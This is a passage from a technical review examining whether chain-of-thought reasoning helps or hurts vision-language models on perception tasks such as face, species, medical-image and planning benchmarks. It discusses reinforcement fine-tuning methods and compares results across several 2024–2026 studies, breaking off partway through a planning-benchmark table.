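*FaceXBench* (2025), a larger set of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces, adds to the doubt about whether CoT hurts because faces are hard to describe. CoT lowered overall scores by 11.8 points for Phi-3.5-Vision, 12.0 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 4.4 for InternVL2-8B. On face recognition, the losses were 19.9, 16.8 and 3.8 points, in the same order. They were about as large on questions about age, gender and race, at 20.2, 13.7 and 3.0 points, even though such traits can be described in common words like "young"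 and "old".

### Aircraft, flowers, cars and pets

Faces are an unusual case because developers train some models to be cautious about them. Species and product categories don't have this problem. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, asked five ordinary open models to name what was in a picture, without giving them a list of options. The four standard datasets covered aircraft variants, flower species, 196 models of car and 37 breeds of cat and dog. The table gives CoT effects in points.

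| Model | Aircraft | Flowers | Cars | Pets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | −1.6 | −0.9 | −25.8 | +10.0 | −4.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −11.2 | −4.7 | −7.4 | +9.7 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −12.3 | −14.8 | −6.1 | +9.9 | −5.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −1.9 | −7.2 | −1.6 | +2.3 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.3 | −13.1 | −5.7 | +5.2 | −3.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, averaged 57.7% with direct answering and 51.8% with CoT. All five models did better on pets with CoT, and three of them gained about 10 points, so Zhu and colleagues are wrong to summarise the table as a loss on every dataset. The averages hide these gains and make the harm on the other datasets look smaller than it was. Without pets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average loss would be 11.1 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to the length of the rationale, based on later experiments that involve further training.

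Pet breeds are also fine-grained categories, so anyone who holds this view has to explain why words help there. Breeds may be easier to describe. A flat face and long fur strongly suggest a Persian, and there are many breed descriptions online, while few people write about how one variant of an airliner differs from the next. That would fit the idea that the harm depends on how good the available vocabulary is. But this explanation was made after the fact, since nobody chose pets in advance as the dataset that was easy to describe.

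Scoring may also play a part. Oddly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 73.0% of cars correctly when answering directly but only 52.5% of pets, with less than a fifth as many categories to choose from. Zhu and colleagues point out a weakness of exact name matching, the rule behind the basic accuracy reward in their training runs. It marks "Datura stramonium" wrong when the label is "thorn apple", although these are the same plant. If the zero-shot scores use the same rule, a model that answers "cocker spaniel" for a dog labelled "English cocker spaniel" gets no credit for a roughly correct answer, and a prompt can change accuracy merely by changing how the model phrases its answers. This could raise or lower scores, so it could account for some of the gains on pets as well as some of the losses on cars.

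### How much of the loss is an artefact of the answer format

The objection about format should be tested directly, because scoring a CoT response requires deciding which part of it is the answer. FaceXBench looked for an option letter at the start of the output, then anywhere in it, then for text resembling one of the options, and marked everything else wrong. This search could easily pick the wrong option when a rationale discusses A and B before settling on C, which probably makes the reported CoT losses look somewhat worse than they were.

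Lawrence, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *You May Speak Freely*, dealt with this by separating the answer from its classification. The model first responds to the image in its own words. The same model then gets that text and the full list of classes, but not the image, and chooses the most likely class. Constrained decoding limits its output at this stage to names on the list. A response that says "thorn apple" can therefore still be assigned to the right class.

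With this method they tried three openings that prompt a model to use CoT: "Let's think step by step", "First," and a sentence about splitting the problem into steps. Across a dataset of 200 bird categories and one of 102 flower categories, the average change was −8.0 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, −15.2 for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and −2.4 for InternVL3-8B. Only InternVL3 on birds improved, by about a point. So the harm on birds and flowers remains even with a much fairer way of reading the answers.

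The comparison isn't quite the CoT effect, however. Lawrence and colleagues' baseline was an open question such as "What is the species of bird in this image?", which the model could answer at whatever length it liked. They also ran a version that told the model to give the species and nothing else, which is closer to direct answering, and scored it with the same two-stage method. Putting their results side by side changes the picture (accuracy in per cent):

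| Model and dataset | Name only | Free answer | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, birds | 47.7 | 59.9 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flowers | 63.2 | 78.0 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, birds | 47.0 | 49.6 | 39.9 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, flowers | 51.2 | 62.2 | 39.2 |
| InternVL3-8B, birds | 13.8 | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| InternVL3-8B, flowers | 32.5 | 37.5 | 30.8 |

In these results, whether CoT hurts fine-grained recognition depends on which kind of direct answer is the baseline. Compared with the name-only instruction, CoT raised Qwen2.5-VL's scores by about 7 points on both datasets, lowered Llama's by 7 and 12, and had mixed effects on InternVL3. The average difference across the six model-dataset pairs was almost zero. Compared with the free answer, CoT scored lower in five of the six pairs.

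The free answer did best in nearly every row, even though it usually contains more words than a bare name. Writing something before or around the name therefore didn't discard what the model had seen. The forced openings may hurt for a narrower reason, such as committing the model to a procedure it carries out badly.

Lawrence and colleagues also applied constrained decoding directly to the open question, so that the model's first token had to begin a species name. Qwen2.5-VL then identified 0.9% of the birds correctly, against 59.9% when it could answer the same question about the same images freely. A careless reader could conclude that free writing improved the model's reasoning, when the 59-point gap came from the answer format.

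The two-stage method also introduces errors. Lawrence and colleagues had people read a sample of free responses and mark the species each one named. When a response clearly named a species on the list, Qwen2.5-VL mapped it to the right class 97.9% of the time, InternVL3 93.3% and Llama only 79.0%. Llama also had by far the largest loss from CoT, and part of that 15-point drop may come from failing to find the answer in its own longer text. The loss for Qwen2.5-VL is harder to explain this way. Both conditions also had a limit of 512 new tokens, so any rationale that ran past it would have been cut off before reaching a conclusion to classify.

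Answer extraction doesn't explain the whole loss, but it affects the size of the loss and sometimes turns it into a gain. Liu and colleagues' result for yes-or-no answers also suggests that extraction isn't the only cause, since a "yes" is easy to find in almost any text and GPT-4o still did worse with CoT.

### Medical images

Medical images can contain details that words miss, such as a faint shadow or a slight irregularity in tissue. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answering with CoT on five medical benchmarks, using seven models, including two trained for medicine and three commercial ones. Accuracy was lower with CoT in 34 of the 35 comparisons, and the other was a tie to within a tenth of a point.

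The average effect of CoT ranged from −1.4 points for Grok-4-Fast to −14.3 for Hulu-Med-7B, a medical model. Gemini 3 Flash, the most capable commercial model tested, lost 5.1 points (72.1% to 67.0%), and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.3. Qwen3-VL gained from CoT on general benchmarks, including science diagrams and mathematics, so the harm isn't a general weakness of that model or of the prompts.

The answer format probably contributes too. The direct prompt asked for "a single word or phrase", which suits benchmarks with short reference answers. Hulu-Med's losses were concentrated on two of the five benchmarks. It dropped 24.1 points on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, and 23.3 on Path-VQA, which covers pathology slides. Because Hulu-Med was trained for medicine, losses that large seem to come at least partly from a change in answer style.

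Wu, Yang and colleagues then tested their explanation that models misread the image early and build on the mistake. For SLAKE, they gave the models the location of the relevant region, a description of the image written by a stronger model, or both. The description alone raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 71.9% to 82.0% with direct answering and from 66.2% to 81.2% with CoT. InternVL3-8B and the two medical models also gained more with CoT than with direct answering.

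At least for these questions, words could capture the decisive details in medical images, since the written descriptions helped much more than they should have otherwise. As with the Rush Hour puzzles, the models couldn't write the descriptions themselves. Some of the descriptions may nearly give the answer away, which would inflate the gains for both prompts. With the region and the description together, CoT overtook direct answering in three of the four models. Wu, Yang and colleagues present this as a reversal, but the margins were between 0.1 and 0.2 points, so it is more accurate to say that CoT caught up. In the fourth model, Hulu-Med, CoT remained more than 10 points behind.

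They also blurred the images progressively, removed them, or replaced them with black ones. Accuracy fell faster with CoT than with direct answering, which still scored fairly high with no usable image. Part of direct answering's lead therefore comes from good guesses based on the wording of the question, much as default guesses may have helped on BedBench's total block counts.

### Detail lost before the first word

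The compression that worries Xie and Alanwar may happen before a model writes anything. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that accuracy falls for every model, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as categories narrow from broad groups to closely related species. The benchmark's developers also trained a simple classifier on the image vectors inside LLaVA, an older open VLM. The classifier identified 79.8% of birds from the vision encoder's original vectors, but only 73.2% after LLaVA had aligned those vectors with its language model. Its accuracy on cars fell from 87.6% to 83.9%. Further training of the whole model on such questions raised the figure for birds to 85.6%, so the detail was still present but hard to extract.

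*Modal Aphasia* (2025) shows that models can fail to put into words even things that are easy to name. In its experiments, models that generate both images and text learned invented names for colours, shapes and similar concepts. The models then drew new combinations of these concepts accurately. But when asked in words which real shape an invented name stood for, one of them, Janus-Pro, was right only about 23% of the time, and shapes were its best category. Colours and shapes have common names, so the difficulty lay in the link between the model's visual knowledge and its vocabulary.

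Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in dermatology. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, they studied MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM from Google. Its vision encoder, used on its own to match images to disease names, beat the full model on four sets of skin images by 7.7 to 13.2 points. The full model strongly tended to diagnose basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the researchers masked the lesion in 200 images, the model still gave a diagnosis 88% of the time.

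Their remedy was a prompt that asks the model to describe the lesion's visible features before naming the disease. This raised diagnostic accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect if words lose what was seen. The model's attention to the image while writing also rose by 30% to 40%, and it declined to answer on the masked images 72% of the time, up from 12%. Describing the lesion seems to have kept the model from making a default guess that had little to do with the image.

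Wang and colleagues also put a short description of each disease next to its name in the list of options. On Fitzpatrick17k, a dataset of skin conditions, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 24.0%. Descriptions shuffled between diseases lowered it to 12.7%, and generic dermatology text of the same length left it unchanged, so the gain came from the content of the descriptions. Dermatologists have long-established terms for what they see, such as "papule" for a small raised bump, and MedGemma has learned many of them. This fits the human experiments, where overshadowing is most likely when people can see more than they can describe.

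## The view that the fault lies in training and in text-only reasoning

MedGemma named skin diseases more accurately when prompted to describe the lesion first, so writing about an image doesn't always hurt. Some researchers attribute the harm to how developers build current models, and offer two explanations. Developers may have trained the models to reason mainly on mathematics, which gives them no practice in identifying the bird in a photograph. Or the models may do badly because they can reason only in text, and would see better if their reasoning could include something closer to an image.

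Under both explanations, reasoning would help with perception if models were trained differently. There is some reason to suspect the training data, which Jin and colleagues blamed for the small gains of open reasoning models. That data has changed little since. For example, *ThinkWise* (2026) trains models to decide when a rationale is worth writing, using 38,000 examples that cover visual mathematics, science and charts.

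An informative test of the prediction compares a model trained to reason about birds with one that had the same training but answers directly. Comparing the trained model with the same model before training is less informative, because any training on labelled photographs of birds should make a model better at naming them. The trained model would probably do better even if its reasoning were useless.

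### Reinforcement fine-tuning, step by step

Most of these experiments use reinforcement fine-tuning, which improves an existing model by rewarding its good answers. (Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, trains a model to reproduce target text that someone supplies.) The usual algorithm is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For a photograph of a flower and a question about its species, one round goes like this:

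1. The current model writes several responses to the question, usually four to eight. Random sampling makes them differ.
2. A program scores each response. In the basic version, a response earns one point for putting its rationale and answer inside the required markers, and one point for the right answer.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group.
4. It changes the model's weights so that better-than-average responses become more probable and worse-than-average ones less probable.
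5. The updated model moves on to the next question.

For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r^1, \dots, r^G$, step 3 gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A^i = \frac{r^i - \text{mean}(r^1,\dots,r^G)}{\text{std}(r^1,\dots,r^G)}$$

If all eight responses have the right format and two name the right species, the two correct responses get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight or none are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

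Step 4 then increases the following quantity, where $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A^i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A^i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, making a correct response more than 20% more probable than before does not increase the objective any further. The last term penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model.

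The reward depends on the answer and the format of the response, but not on whether the rationale is true. The update still reinforces every word of a successful response, even if the rationale did not contribute to the success. If short rationales accompany correct answers more often than long ones, the model will learn to write short ones.

### Training on recognition, with and without a rationale

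In *To Think or Not To Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made the most direct test of whether the fault lies in mathematical training data, because they trained models to reason about recognition itself. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B on four photographs per category from 11 datasets, which include flowers, cars, aircraft, pets, textures and satellite images. The questions listed possible names to choose from. One version had to write a rationale before its answer, while the other had to output only the answer and was rewarded only when its whole output matched the label.

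The model averaged 62.2% before fine-tuning and 70.7% after supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement fine-tuning, it averaged 81.3% with rationales and 84.4% without. Li and colleagues say the version without rationales scored higher on 10 of the 11 datasets, but by their figures it scored higher on nine, tied on aircraft and scored 1.1 points lower on pets. The gaps on cars (12.3 points) and satellite images (8.6) make up 60% of the total difference.

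So training on recognition greatly improved the model, but adding rationales made the improvement smaller. Li and colleagues ran the same comparison on other tasks and with a larger model. The table gives accuracy after training with rationales minus accuracy after training without them, in percentage points. Because the two models were trained separately, each difference reflects what they learned as well as the rationale's effect during answering.

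| Test | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (four datasets) | −7.4 | −4.6 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position, depth and distance) | −6.4 | −0.3 |
| PuzzleVQA (visual puzzles) | −18.4 | −14.1 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | −3.9 | +5.5 |
| MathVision (competition mathematics) | +3.0 | +3.6 |

The gains are in mathematics. The smaller model often wrote trivial rationales that contributed nothing to its answers, and its MathVista score fell on every type of question except word problems. Li and colleagues trained no model larger than 7 billion parameters, so these results don't show whether bigger models would learn to reason better about images.

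They then tested whether the rationale does its damage during training or when the model answers. When they gave the rationale-trained models an empty rationale at test time, scores on CV-Bench and the puzzles rose but stayed well below those of the models trained without rationales. In another version, the model answered first and explained afterwards, so the explanation couldn't lead it to a wrong answer. On CV-Bench, the 2B model got 70.4% when it reasoned first, 73.7% when it reasoned afterwards and 76.8% when it never reasoned. Both experiments suggest that models learn less when trained with rationales, in addition to any harm the rationale does at test time. A likely reason is that the reward for one correct word is spread over a long response.

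The classification results are more mixed. Models trained with rationales did better with a rationale than without one when tested on the dataset they had trained on, and this held for all 11 datasets. This is a positive CoT effect on perception in the strict sense, although the models had been trained only to answer that way. On datasets they hadn't trained on, the rationale often lowered accuracy, except for pets and aircraft. CoT also helped on pets for every model without this training that Zhu and colleagues tested.

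Li and colleagues trained models to choose whether to write a rationale, rewarding both formats equally. The 7B model wrote one for all the mathematics questions, 99.6% of CV-Bench questions and none of the puzzles, while the 2B model stopped writing them. Accuracy was generally close to or above that of the better fixed strategy, but each model settled on one format per type of task instead of deciding question by question. Prompting alone seems too weak to make a model choose. *Think or Not?* (2025) found that a model still wrote full rationales after being told it could skip them, although on one agent task 14.5% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B were right only without a rationale.

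### Rationales that shrink during training

Zhu and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on the four datasets from their tests of untrained models. They also used four images per category, but gave the model no list of names to choose from. During training with rationales, the rationales got shorter as accuracy rose and ended up shorter than the untrained model's. Li and colleagues had seen the same thing, with sudden drops in length when the reward jumped.

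*GenCLS++* (2025) found that responses also often shrink when language models learn to classify text, and that rationales didn't improve accuracy there either. Because text classification involves no image detail to lose, the shrinking doesn't prove that verbal reasoning interferes with perception. It may happen whenever a task has no intermediate steps worth writing. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the model might be exploiting a reward that doesn't depend on what the rationale contains.

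To test the effect of length directly, they gave an extra point to any rationale whose length fell within a chosen range. As they raised the range in stages from 0–20 characters to 60–80, accuracy fell on all four datasets. They call this the "Cost of Thinking" and conclude that length is the key factor.

Even the long rationales are short. "The petals are yellow with dark centres, which suggests a black-eyed Susan" has about 75 characters and would count as one of them. Eighty characters is too few to name two similar species and compare them. The experiment shows that models do worse when made to write one short sentence than when allowed to write almost nothing. It didn't test longer reasoning, such as a careful paragraph, and requiring a narrow character range could itself interfere with learning.

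Poor rationales could also explain the harm, so Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write better ones for supervised fine-tuning. They gave GPT-4o the image and the correct label and had it write up to 100 words of reasoning that led to the label. The table compares this with their other training methods (accuracy in per cent).

| Training of Qwen2-VL-2B | Aircraft | Flowers | Cars | Pets | Average |
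|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 78.3 | 74.8 | 80.0 | 87.6 | 80.2 |
| Supervised, GPT-4o rationales | 73.9 | 74.4 | 52.3 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| Reinforcement, rationales of any length | 75.6 | 74.1 | 95.7 | 86.0 | 82.9 |
| ReFine-RFT, answers only | 78.7 | 81.4 | 93.1 | 87.6 | 85.2 |
| ReFine-RFT, very short rationales | 79.3 | 81.0 | 97.1 | 88.6 | 86.5 |

Training on answers alone beat training on GPT-4o's rationales by 8.2 points on average, but 85% of that gap comes from cars. The two were practically equal on flowers and pets. It is also unclear how useful the rationales were for training, because GPT-4o already had the answer and could justify a label without showing how to find it.

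The scoring rule may add to the gap on cars. Zhu and colleagues marked an answer correct if it contained the label or the label contained it, so "Dodge Dakota" passes for "2007 Dodge Dakota Club Cab". A model that names cars vaguely can score higher than one that gives a wrong year. The same rule accepts "cocker spaniel" for "English cocker spaniel", so partial names can't explain why the untrained models did so poorly on pets when answering directly. The method of fine-tuning mattered more than the rationales. The answers-only figure of 80.2% comes from LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Updating all the weights on answers alone gave 55.6%.

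Zhu and colleagues built a training method, ReFine-RFT, on these findings. It rewards the right format, the right answer and a rationale of 0 to 10 characters. It also gives partial credit based on a larger model's grade of each answer from 0 to 10 and on how close the answer is in meaning to the label. GRPO normally adds the rewards together before comparing responses, while ReFine-RFT compares responses on each reward separately and adds the results. With only the two basic rewards, this change raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points under LoRA. Adding the length reward raised accuracy on aircraft from 76.3% to 78.5% and on pets from 86.8% to 87.5%.

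The best version of ReFine-RFT beat the answers-only version by 1.3 points, but this lead is not evidence that reasoning helps. Its nominal CoT is a rationale of ten characters, a word or two, so it is direct answering in a different format.

### Fine-R1

In *Fine-R1*, He, Geng and Peng (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that trained CoT makes models much better at fine-grained recognition. They trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL in two stages.

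The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on just 404 rationales. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, described each training image several times, and an automatic filter kept the visual features that were most informative about the correct category. The larger model then wrote a rationale in four parts: an analysis of the image, a list of up to four candidate categories, a comparison of them and a prediction. He and colleagues sampled rationales until the prediction matched the label and checked the results by hand.

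The second stage is reinforcement fine-tuning with three images at a time: the image in question, another from the same category and one from the most similar other category. The model writes five responses for each of the two images that share a category, and the algorithm scores all ten together. This exposes the model to more of the variation within a category. The third image serves to penalise responses that would fit the wrong category just as well. For a response $o$ to question $q$, the method looks at the ratio

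$$g = \frac{P(o \mid x, q)}{P(o \mid x', q)}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to the response, $x$ is the correct image and $x'$ is the lookalike. The training pushes this ratio up. A rationale that says only "a black-and-white woodpecker with a white back" is about as probable for a hairy woodpecker as for a downy one, so its ratio is near 1 and it earns little. This is a direct attempt to fix the loss of detail in words, because it rewards the model for writing things that depend on the particular image.

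He and colleagues used six datasets, the four from Zhu and colleagues' experiments plus birds and dogs. They trained on four images for each of 60% of the categories and kept the other 40% to test the model on new categories. When the model had to choose from a list, Fine-R1-7B averaged 88.7%, against 80.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When it had to produce the name itself, the share of responses that contained the exact label rose from 46.2% to 60.6%. The reported gain of 23.8 points is in the similarity in meaning between the answer and the label, which is not a measure of accuracy.

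Those comparisons are with an untrained model. He and colleagues also trained the 3B model in other ways, and these are the more useful results (accuracy in per cent, choosing from a list):

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Categories in training | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 71.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.4 | 65.8 |
| Reinforcement, with rationales | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| Reinforcement, answers only | 80.9 | 71.4 |
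| Fine-R1 | 89.0 | 81.4 |

Fine-R1 beats the answers-only model by 8.1 points on familiar categories and 10.0 on new ones. The middle rows are also consistent with Li and colleagues' results, since reinforcement fine-tuning with rationales but without the 404 examples first left the model worse than before on the categories it trained on. Asking the untrained model to think step by step changed its overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

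The answers-only model differs from Fine-R1 in more than the rationale, because it also skipped the first training stage and the training with lookalike images. He and colleagues don't report results for an answers-only model with the triplet training, or the accuracy of Fine-R1 when it answers directly. Without these results, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from writing a rationale at test time and how much from better training.

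Most of the gain seems to come from the first stage. For the 3B model, it accounts for 13.3 of the 16.4 points gained on the similarity measure. It raised openPangu-VL-7B's accuracy from 71.8% to 82.8%, and the second stage added only 0.1 points. The 404 rationales also contain a much larger model's knowledge of which features mark each category, which bare labels lack. A model could absorb that knowledge in training and then use it without writing out its reasoning.

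One of He and colleagues' analyses makes this more plausible. They gave each model a bird image and a question containing either the right or the wrong species name, then examined its internal state after it had read them but before it wrote any rationale. Fine-R1's states separated the right names from the wrong ones more cleanly than the base model's did. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal image features identified birds about equally well for both, at 84.3% for the base model and 85.0% for Fine-R1. The training seems to have taught the model to use visual detail it already had.

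### Whether the two results conflict

They conflict less than their titles suggest.

| | Zhu and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B |
| Datasets | Aircraft, flowers, cars, pets | The same four, plus birds and dogs |
| New categories in the test | No | Yes, 40% of categories |
| Written rationales for training | Up to 100 words, by GPT-4o | Four-part comparison, by Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
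| Rationale length in the final method | Rewarded if 0–10 characters | No length reward |
| Answers-only control | Same model, data and rewards | Lacks the first stage and lookalike images |

Training on written rationales greatly improved on the untrained model in both studies. Zhu and colleagues' model rose from 56.0% to 72.0%, but they call this a failure because training on answers alone reached 80.2%. He and colleagues have no equally well-matched figure for answer-only training.

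The main disagreement is about the length of reasoning. If Zhu and colleagues were right that longer reasoning consistently lowers accuracy in fine-grained recognition, Fine-R1's four-part comparisons should lower its accuracy substantially. Fine-R1 might succeed despite them, but it is at least as likely that the content of a rationale matters more than its length. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the quality of reasoning during reinforcement fine-tuning.

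The best remaining argument for Fine-R1 concerns new categories, where a habit of comparing candidates could be more useful because a model can't memorise labels it never sees. But Li and colleagues also tested categories that were missing from training, and their model did better without rationales (81.9%) than with them (79.2%). No teacher guided their rationales, which could account for the difference. The obvious experiment is to run Fine-R1's full training without the rationales, which would take little compute at this scale. Until someone does, I would rely more on the results from Zhu and colleagues and Li and colleagues to judge the effect of rationales, and treat Fine-R1 as evidence that good teaching can at least make rationales compatible with accurate recognition.

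### Putting visual information into the chain

The other explanation is that the fault lies in reasoning only in text. If so, better examples may not be enough, and the remedy is to include something other than words in the rationale.

Qin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Visual-Thought*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to produce what they call continuous visual tokens in the middle of its response. These are vectors that don't correspond to any word. The model generates them itself, unlike the visual tokens from the vision encoder. The main version uses 16: eight for object outlines, four for depth and four for general visual features.

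To make the vectors carry visual information, the researchers trained the model alongside specialised vision models. Small decoders reconstructed object outlines and a depth map from the vectors, and the reconstruction errors fed back into the VLM's training. The decoders are not needed at test time, but the vectors stay in the sequence, and the model can use them as it writes its answer.

On CV-Bench, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 80.0%, with a 14-point gain on its depth questions and only 1.2 points on counting. Some of that came from the extra training data, which included counting and depth questions. Qin and colleagues controlled for this by fine-tuning the model on the same data without the new tokens:

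| Benchmark | Base model | Same data, no visual tokens | With visual tokens | Gain over same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 74.5 | 76.6 | 80.0 | +3.4 |
| BLINK | 55.7 | 55.5 | 56.0 | +0.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 68.6 | 70.7 | 71.6 | +0.9 |
| MMStar (perception parts) | 67.1 | 68.0 | 69.2 | +1.2 |
| MMVP | 56.0 | 55.3 | 58.7 | +3.4 |
| V* | 76.4 | 77.5 | 78.0 | +0.5 |
| HRBench (4K images) | 68.6 | 68.6 | 72.9 | +4.3 |

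The average gain is 2.0 points over direct fine-tuning, compared with 2.8 over the base model. Sixteen tokens with no visual training did no better than no tokens on most benchmarks, so the visual content matters. Adding tokens doesn't always help, since 32 outline tokens lowered the CV-Bench score to 73.9%. Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on their data to write ordinary text rationales, which often lowered its scores on these benchmarks. The visual tokens therefore look better when compared with text CoT than with direct answering, but the comparison with direct answering is the one that shows whether reasoning helps perception.

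Whether this is reasoning is debatable. The tokens learn to encode the same outlines and depth maps whatever the question is. In a published example, the rationale is a single sentence that introduces each set of tokens before the answer. That is more like a second look at the whole image than a series of steps. The approach supports the idea that text loses something useful, but it doesn't show that a model can reason through a visual problem in pictures. Generated pictures didn't reliably beat text in Zeller and colleagues' puzzles, which is a reason not to assume that it can.

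### Calling tools, cropping and zooming

An older approach keeps the reasoning in text and uses other programs for perception. In *LATTE*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to call specialised vision tools while they reason. Each step has a thought, an action such as reading text or estimating an object's depth, and the tool's result. To work out how much petrol a budget will buy, for example, the model can call a text reader on a photograph of the price board and then divide the budget by the price.

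GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Ma and colleagues kept its reasoning when the final answer was right and otherwise used only the correct answer. As the right control, they used models trained to answer the same questions directly. With 293,000 training examples, tool use raised the average on three perception benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.6 points, depending on the base model. On three benchmarks that also need reasoning, the gains were 5.6 to 9.2 points.

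A smaller experiment, with 98,000 examples for each method, separates the effect of the tools from that of the text. Ma and colleagues rewrote their examples as ordinary rationales, following an earlier method, VPD, and also trained a model on rationales from the LLaVA-CoT dataset. The table shows the change in points relative to direct-answer training.

| Training examples | Perception benchmarks | Perception and reasoning benchmarks |
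|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT, text rationales | −4.7 | +7.7 |
| VPD, LATTE's examples as text | +0.2 | +2.8 |
| LATTE, with tools | +2.6 | +10.2 |

In the LLaVA-CoT row, text rationales again help on reasoning and hurt on perception. The other two rows start from the same examples, so the 2.4-point difference between them on perception is a fair estimate of what the tools added. Most of what the tools return is also text, such as a price, a list of objects or a depth value. The gain therefore came largely from putting more accurate facts into the rationale, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that text is the wrong medium for perception. In the earlier formula, the tools raise $r$, the chance that the written facts are right.

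Cropping and zooming put a new image into the chain, whereas a model fine-tuned to re-check the image goes back to the tokens it already has. In Qwen2.5-VL, a bird's head that fills 140 by 140 pixels produces 25 visual tokens. Cropped and enlarged to four times its width and height, it produces 400. Enlarging adds no detail that the original file lacks, but it gives the language model more tokens to read that detail from. If the software had shrunk the photograph to fit a size limit, a crop from the original also recovers detail that the model never received.

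LATTE's tools included cropping and zooming, but the examples GPT-4o wrote mostly used the tools for listing objects and reading text. LATTE's gains over direct answering are therefore decent evidence that tools help, but weak evidence that image operations do.

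## Whether verbal reasoning helps with world knowledge and planning

CoT has had mixed results on world knowledge and planning. On a single planning benchmark, a CoT prompt raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 37 points on one set of tasks and lowered it by 13 on another. People often expect CoT to help most in these areas because a language model has already learned many facts and procedures from text and only has to combine them. The model should therefore need less help of the kind LATTE's tools gave, which mostly put more accurate facts into the rationale.

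### Recalling a fact and combining several

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and asked which city it is in. The model only has to recognise the tower and recall one fact. A rationale might still help a little, because writing "Eiffel Tower" gives the model a name from which to retrieve the city. If the question is whether the tower is older than the bridge beside it, the model needs two names, two dates and a comparison. It can easily write these down, which saves it from doing everything in one step.

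Many science questions also need a calculation, which may explain why chain-of-thought prompting raised the scores of Jin and colleagues' models by 2.9 points on MMMU but lowered them by 3.3 on the knowledge-based questions of A-OKVQA. MMMU consists of university-level exam questions, which often require applying a formula as well as recalling it. A-OKVQA asks about everyday photographs, and a model that has recognised the scene usually only has to pick an option. Sprague and colleagues' text-only results on MMLU are consistent with this, since the gain came mostly from questions with an equals sign. If MMMU is similar, chain-of-thought prompting helps on science questions because of the calculations and has little effect on recalling the knowledge they require.

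Comparing results on MMMU questions that need a calculation with results on those that need only a fact would test this explanation. Until someone reports that comparison, the explanation is a reasonable guess. It explains the gain in science better than the loss on everyday photographs, where we would expect almost no effect. That loss is small, at fewer than seven questions out of 200 for the average model.

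Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't always help with questions that need specialist knowledge either. For example, it lowered performance on medical images. It can also fail on questions that require combining facts if the model gets the image wrong, as when the early ScienceQA model made up details about the magnets' poles.

### When the answer is already a list of steps

Planning questions differ from knowledge questions because even a direct answer contains several steps. If a model is asked how to put a book away in a closed drawer, it writes "open the drawer, pick up the book, put it inside" even without a CoT prompt, and it writes each action before choosing the next. A CoT prompt adds explanation, such as a description of the scene, a reason for each step, or a note of what will have changed afterwards. The CoT effect in planning is therefore the effect of adding this explanation to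 steps the model would have written anyway.

### Blocks and household chores

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared the two prompts in two simulated worlds, each with 75 tasks. In Blocksworld, the model sees a picture of coloured blocks stacked in columns and has to rearrange them by moving the top block of one column onto another. In the household world, a robot does chores such as sorting books, locking every window or packing food for work.

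At each turn, the model gets an image of the current state, the goal in words, a list of possible actions and a record of what it has already tried. In the household world, it also gets a written description of objects the robot can't currently see. The model writes a complete plan, the simulator carries out only the first action, and the model plans again. The CoT prompt includes an instruction to write a detailed explanation before the plan.

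The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three difficulty levels. The first five models did best of the 21 open models that Merler and colleagues screened. The two OpenAI models are there for reference.

| Model | Blocksworld, direct | Blocksworld, CoT | CoT effect | Household, direct | Household, CoT | CoT effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.3 | 12.0 | +2.7 | 50.7 | 32.0 | −18.7 |
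| InternVL3 78B | 2.7 | 4.0 | +1.3 | 36.0 | 16.0 | −20.0 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 16.0 | 4.0 | −12.0 | 24.0 | 14.7 | −9.3 |
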